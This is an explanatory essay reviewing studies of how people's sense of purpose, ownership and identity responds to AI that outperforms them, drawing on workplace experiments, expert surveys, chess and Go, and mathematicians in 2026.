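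How people respond to a better machine may also depend on whether they think they are competing with it. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies of the zero-sum belief that people and AI can each gain only if the other loses. This belief made people more averse to AI because they saw it as a threat to human identity. People defended themselves partly by denying that AI was competent. The effect was stronger when AI was superior to people and weaker when the task was dangerous. Wang presented this work as a conference poster, and the abstract includes no sample sizes or effect sizes.

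Zero-sum thinking about technology seems to be common. In *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis describe six studies with 39,004 participants in total. Most respondents believed that people lose some of their independence when technology becomes better able to act on its own. This belief made them less willing to adopt new technology, but the aversion weakened when the researchers challenged the idea of a fixed amount of autonomy, or when the technology's goals matched people's own. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) found in four experiments with 2,702 participants that describing an AI system as autonomous made it seem more threatening than describing it as able to feel. So part of what people fear is losing control to machines, rather than being outperformed by them.

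### Doing a task with AI's help

Researchers have paid more attention to people who use AI as a helper. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a 2026 *Scientific Reports* study of about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. Participants did two writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first, one group wrote without AI, another used AI to develop their own ideas, and a third copied and pasted the AI's answers. Everyone did the second task without AI.

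After the first task, people who had pasted AI's answers reported nearly 20% less ownership of the result than those who had written their own. They also felt nearly 10% less confident that they could do such work unaided and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. The group that had collaborated with AI gave about the same ratings as the group that had worked without it.

Pasting raised ratings of enjoyment and satisfaction by up to 29%. But when these people had to write the second text themselves, they were 21% less satisfied with the result than people who had written both texts unaided. Their confidence and sense of meaning also stayed lower.

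People felt little ownership of the text they pasted, which is unsurprising because the researchers had told them to paste it. Their loss of confidence in the work they then did themselves is more interesting, but the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so the effect may not have lasted until the next day. The study was also too small to show that collaborating is as good as working alone, because with about 90 people in each group it could easily have missed a difference of up to about 0.4 standard deviations.

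Several other studies found similar drawbacks. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help reduced 408 participants' sense of meaning and ownership, though less so among those satisfied with their jobs. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) reports that people who had used generative AI for a task were then much less keen to do a task without it. In *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration*, people's ratings of their confidence in solving problems creatively fell from 4.10 before a creative task with AI to 3.67 afterwards. A control group's ratings did not change significantly.

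*The New Social Image* comes closer to the experience of having a better colleague, because its 50 participants imagined working in a team with AI. Highly capable systems that took initiative could make the work feel less meaningful to participants and less like their own. However, the sample was small, and people are often poor at predicting how they would feel.

There are also null results:

- **Self-esteem.** *It's better than me*, published in a journal for student research, surveyed 121 adults and found no significant link between how often they used AI and their self-esteem about their performance. A sample of that size would usually detect a correlation of 0.25 or more but could miss a weaker one.
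- **Control.** *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, which pools earlier experiments, found no significant difference in people's sense of control between artificial and human partners. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an online artificial partner*, found that people with an artificial partner said they felt less in control, while an indirect measure suggested that they felt more.
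- **Job satisfaction.** Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, review a Finnish study in which people who used AI more were no more or less satisfied with their jobs and were slightly more engaged in them. In another study, access to ChatGPT made professionals more satisfied, but the effect disappeared within two weeks.

A survey of 516 knowledge workers in China linked collaborating with AI to finding work more meaningful. Much seems to depend on how people use AI. Asianet Newsable describes a 2026 study in which participants who questioned, changed or rejected AI's suggestions felt more confident in their thinking and had a stronger sense that the ideas were their own. The finding is a correlation, and confident people may be more willing to disagree with a machine in the first place.

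If collaboration protects people's sense of meaning, it probably does so because they still have something to add. None of these studies tested what happens when a person can only make the AI's work worse. Someone in that position might discuss a draft with AI for an hour and still feel much like the people who pasted in its answers.

### Reading about AI, or learning that it did the work

When AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people often responded by talking about what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested whether this was a general pattern. They listed 20 human attributes, ten that AI seemed to share, such as logic, language and memory, and ten that seemed distinctive to people, such as humour, morality, love and having a personality. A survey of 200 people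 confirmed that the public saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the distinctive attributes.

About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable abilities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. The same thing happened in a later experiment when the researchers only mentioned that AI was improving. Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect.

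The researchers had expected people to also rate logic and the other attributes humans share with machines as less essential to being human, but they didn't. This makes the response seem less like an attempt to belittle what machines do well. Someone who learns that machines can reason can fairly think that reasoning no longer sets people apart, and these readers still considered it essential to being human.

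The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. Writing for SPSP, a society for social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such models every day would still react this way, and what will happen as machines acquire more of the traits that seem distinctively human. Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found a more worrying response. When machines showed social and emotional skills, people attributed a humanlike mind to them and then saw actual people, particularly employees, as less human.

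A person can think love is essential to being human and still feel useless at work, so neither result is about purpose. Nikolova and colleagues measured something closer to purpose. In early 2025, they asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to help choose a slogan encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone rated the same three slogans, but half believed a marketing professional had written them and half believed AI software had. Before and after, participants rated how meaningful the task was on a scale from 1 to 7. At the end, they could suggest a slogan of their own.

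Believing that AI had written the slogans lowered ratings of the task's meaning by 0.087 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations. This very small effect was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two countries. In the Netherlands, ratings fell by 0.47 points even among people who believed a professional had written the slogans, so doing the task reduced its meaning about six times as much as the AI label did.

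The effect on effort was larger. About 26% of participants offered a slogan, and the AI label reduced this share by 3.4 percentage points. The drop was about 4.5 points in the Netherlands and less than one point in the United States, though this difference could be due to chance. An earlier experiment found the opposite effect. Among people who went on to a typing task after reading a short story, those who thought AI had written the story typed about 19% more words.

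Participants in the slogan study also rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they thought AI had written them, so they were probably not holding back because a machine had outdone them. They may have felt that the campaign mattered less if nobody had cared enough to write for it, or seen no point in adding to something a machine had already finished.

Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* suggests that even small effects could add up if workers see AI's output often. People might equally get used to it, and a single short task can't show which is more likely.

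*When the Source Is Artificial* (Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues, 2026) also found that the label mattered more than the quality of the work. The 138 participants watched a short video and felt worse if they thought AI had made it, whether or not it contained obvious errors. If people mainly disliked being outperformed, an AI video with obvious errors should have bothered them less, although a study this small could have missed a modest difference.

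### What experts expect by 2035

Half-hour experiments reveal little about the effects of living with better machines for ten years. Around the start of 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked technology experts to predict those effects in a canvass called "Being Human in 2035". Of the 301 respondents, 61% expected AI to bring at least deep and meaningful change to human life. Half expected roughly equal changes for better and worse, 23% expected changes mostly for the worse, and 16% mostly for the better.

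The experts also considered 12 human traits. For nine of them, including people's sense of agency and their sense of identity and purpose, more experts expected AI to do harm than good. They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

The respondents in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III* disagree about what would happen to people whose identity depends on work. Jonathan Grudin writes that AI can make skilled workers more productive while taking away the parts of the job they enjoy. He expects those who don't miss creative work or human company to do best. Andy Opel thinks separating identity from paid work would leave more room for care and creativity, but only if everyone's basic needs were met.

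The percentages describe the people who chose to reply, not experts in general, and those with strong views about AI were probably more likely to reply. The question's wording may also have influenced their answers, since it assumed people's "deepening partnership with and dependence upon AI". The Imagining the Digital Future Center ran another canvass in 2026, and most participants worried chiefly that people would lose agency and hand over their thinking to machines, according to its publication *The Essays*. These predictions about how other people will feel are weaker evidence than the experience of people whom machines have already outperformed.

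### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess players have had the longest time to adjust. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov devised Advanced Chess, in which people and computers play as a team. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, they contributed equally at first, but the programs eventually became so strong that people had nothing to add. Even Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, would make a program play worse.

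People kept playing chess after computers surpassed them. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many members rarely play, and the pandemic, online streamers and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* contributed a lot to the growth. Still, chess probably would not have grown so much if most people thought that losing to machines had made it pointless. Carlsen has said that he doesn't think of computers as opponents and finds it more interesting to beat people.

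Computers did change chess. Tournaments stopped adjourning long games overnight, partly because players could use a computer to find the best moves. Organisers now search players for hidden devices. Professionals memorise so much computer analysis of the opening moves that Carlsen has promoted a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, so players must think for themselves from the first move.

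Go players had much less warning. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in the game's history, four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that he had stopped enjoying the game, and warned that people in other fields would face the same thing.

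Lee's retirement is the clearest example of a leading player losing a sense of purpose because a machine played better. His declining results and a dispute with South Korea's professional association may also have contributed to his decision. Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player when AlphaGo beat him 3–0 in 2017, compared the program to a god of Go but kept competing. Shin Jin-seo, who later became the strongest human player, studied AI's moves so closely that Korean fans nicknamed him "Shintelligence".

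AI also made professionals better at Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Tom Griffiths analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one that a superhuman Go program would have chosen. Human moves improved significantly after such programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that no one had played before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years. Some of the improvement must come from copying the programs, since a move that is new to human Go may be one that a player has seen on a screen.

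Chess and Go are good evidence that people can enjoy an activity, work hard at it and admire those who excel at it after machines have become far better. They are weaker evidence about work that other people need. A chess audience wants to see what two people will do, even if their moves aren't the best possible, and the rules keep machines out. But a patient needs the right diagnosis, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

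Part of chess does resemble this kind of work. Human judgement still matters in a contest between people, but it has lost most of its value as a source of answers, since players who want to know the best move now ask a program. The number of players is also a poor measure of what happens to the people who suffer most when machines take over. The game could look healthy because millions of new amateurs had joined, even if a few professionals had lost their purpose.

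### Mathematicians and theorists in 2026

Mathematics is closer to ordinary work than chess is, because other people use the results. It also resembles a contest, since researchers build reputations by being first to prove something. By late 2026, AI had started to disrupt how they earn those reputations.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, which the conference makes public under the authors' names, and an author must explain each paper in a video. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The conference listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences.

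The committee wants evidence that a person understands the result, whoever or whatever found it, whereas chess tournaments try to keep machines out. A video is a fairly weak test, since an author could rehearse an explanation that AI had written. Answers to an expert's unexpected questions would be harder to fake.

Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of faculty members in the field want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A long list of papers was reasonable evidence of ability when a good paper took months of skilled work, but it is much weaker evidence if a model can write one in an afternoon.

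These proposals fit the view that the deeper aim of science is understanding, and they let people earn respect when machines find most of the results. But they don't make a theorist's work necessary. A department might hire her because she understands a proof, but an engineer who only needs the result could get it from a machine.

Mathematicians' accounts are more cheerful than Lee Sedol's. In November 2025, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers described asking GPT-5 about a statement he needed for a proof. It proved the statement in about 20 seconds, and he guessed it would have taken him about an hour. He concluded that mathematicians had entered a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI speeds up their research but still needs them. In July 2026, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, about an example found with AI that settled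 an old question in algebra. He noted that the example was extremely quick to check but very unlikely to have come from brute-force search.

Both men were already famous for their own discoveries, so they had less to lose than a student who hoped to become known by proving a theorem. Gowers was also describing a time when AI still needed mathematicians, so his enjoyment is poor evidence of how they would feel if that time ended as soon as he expected.
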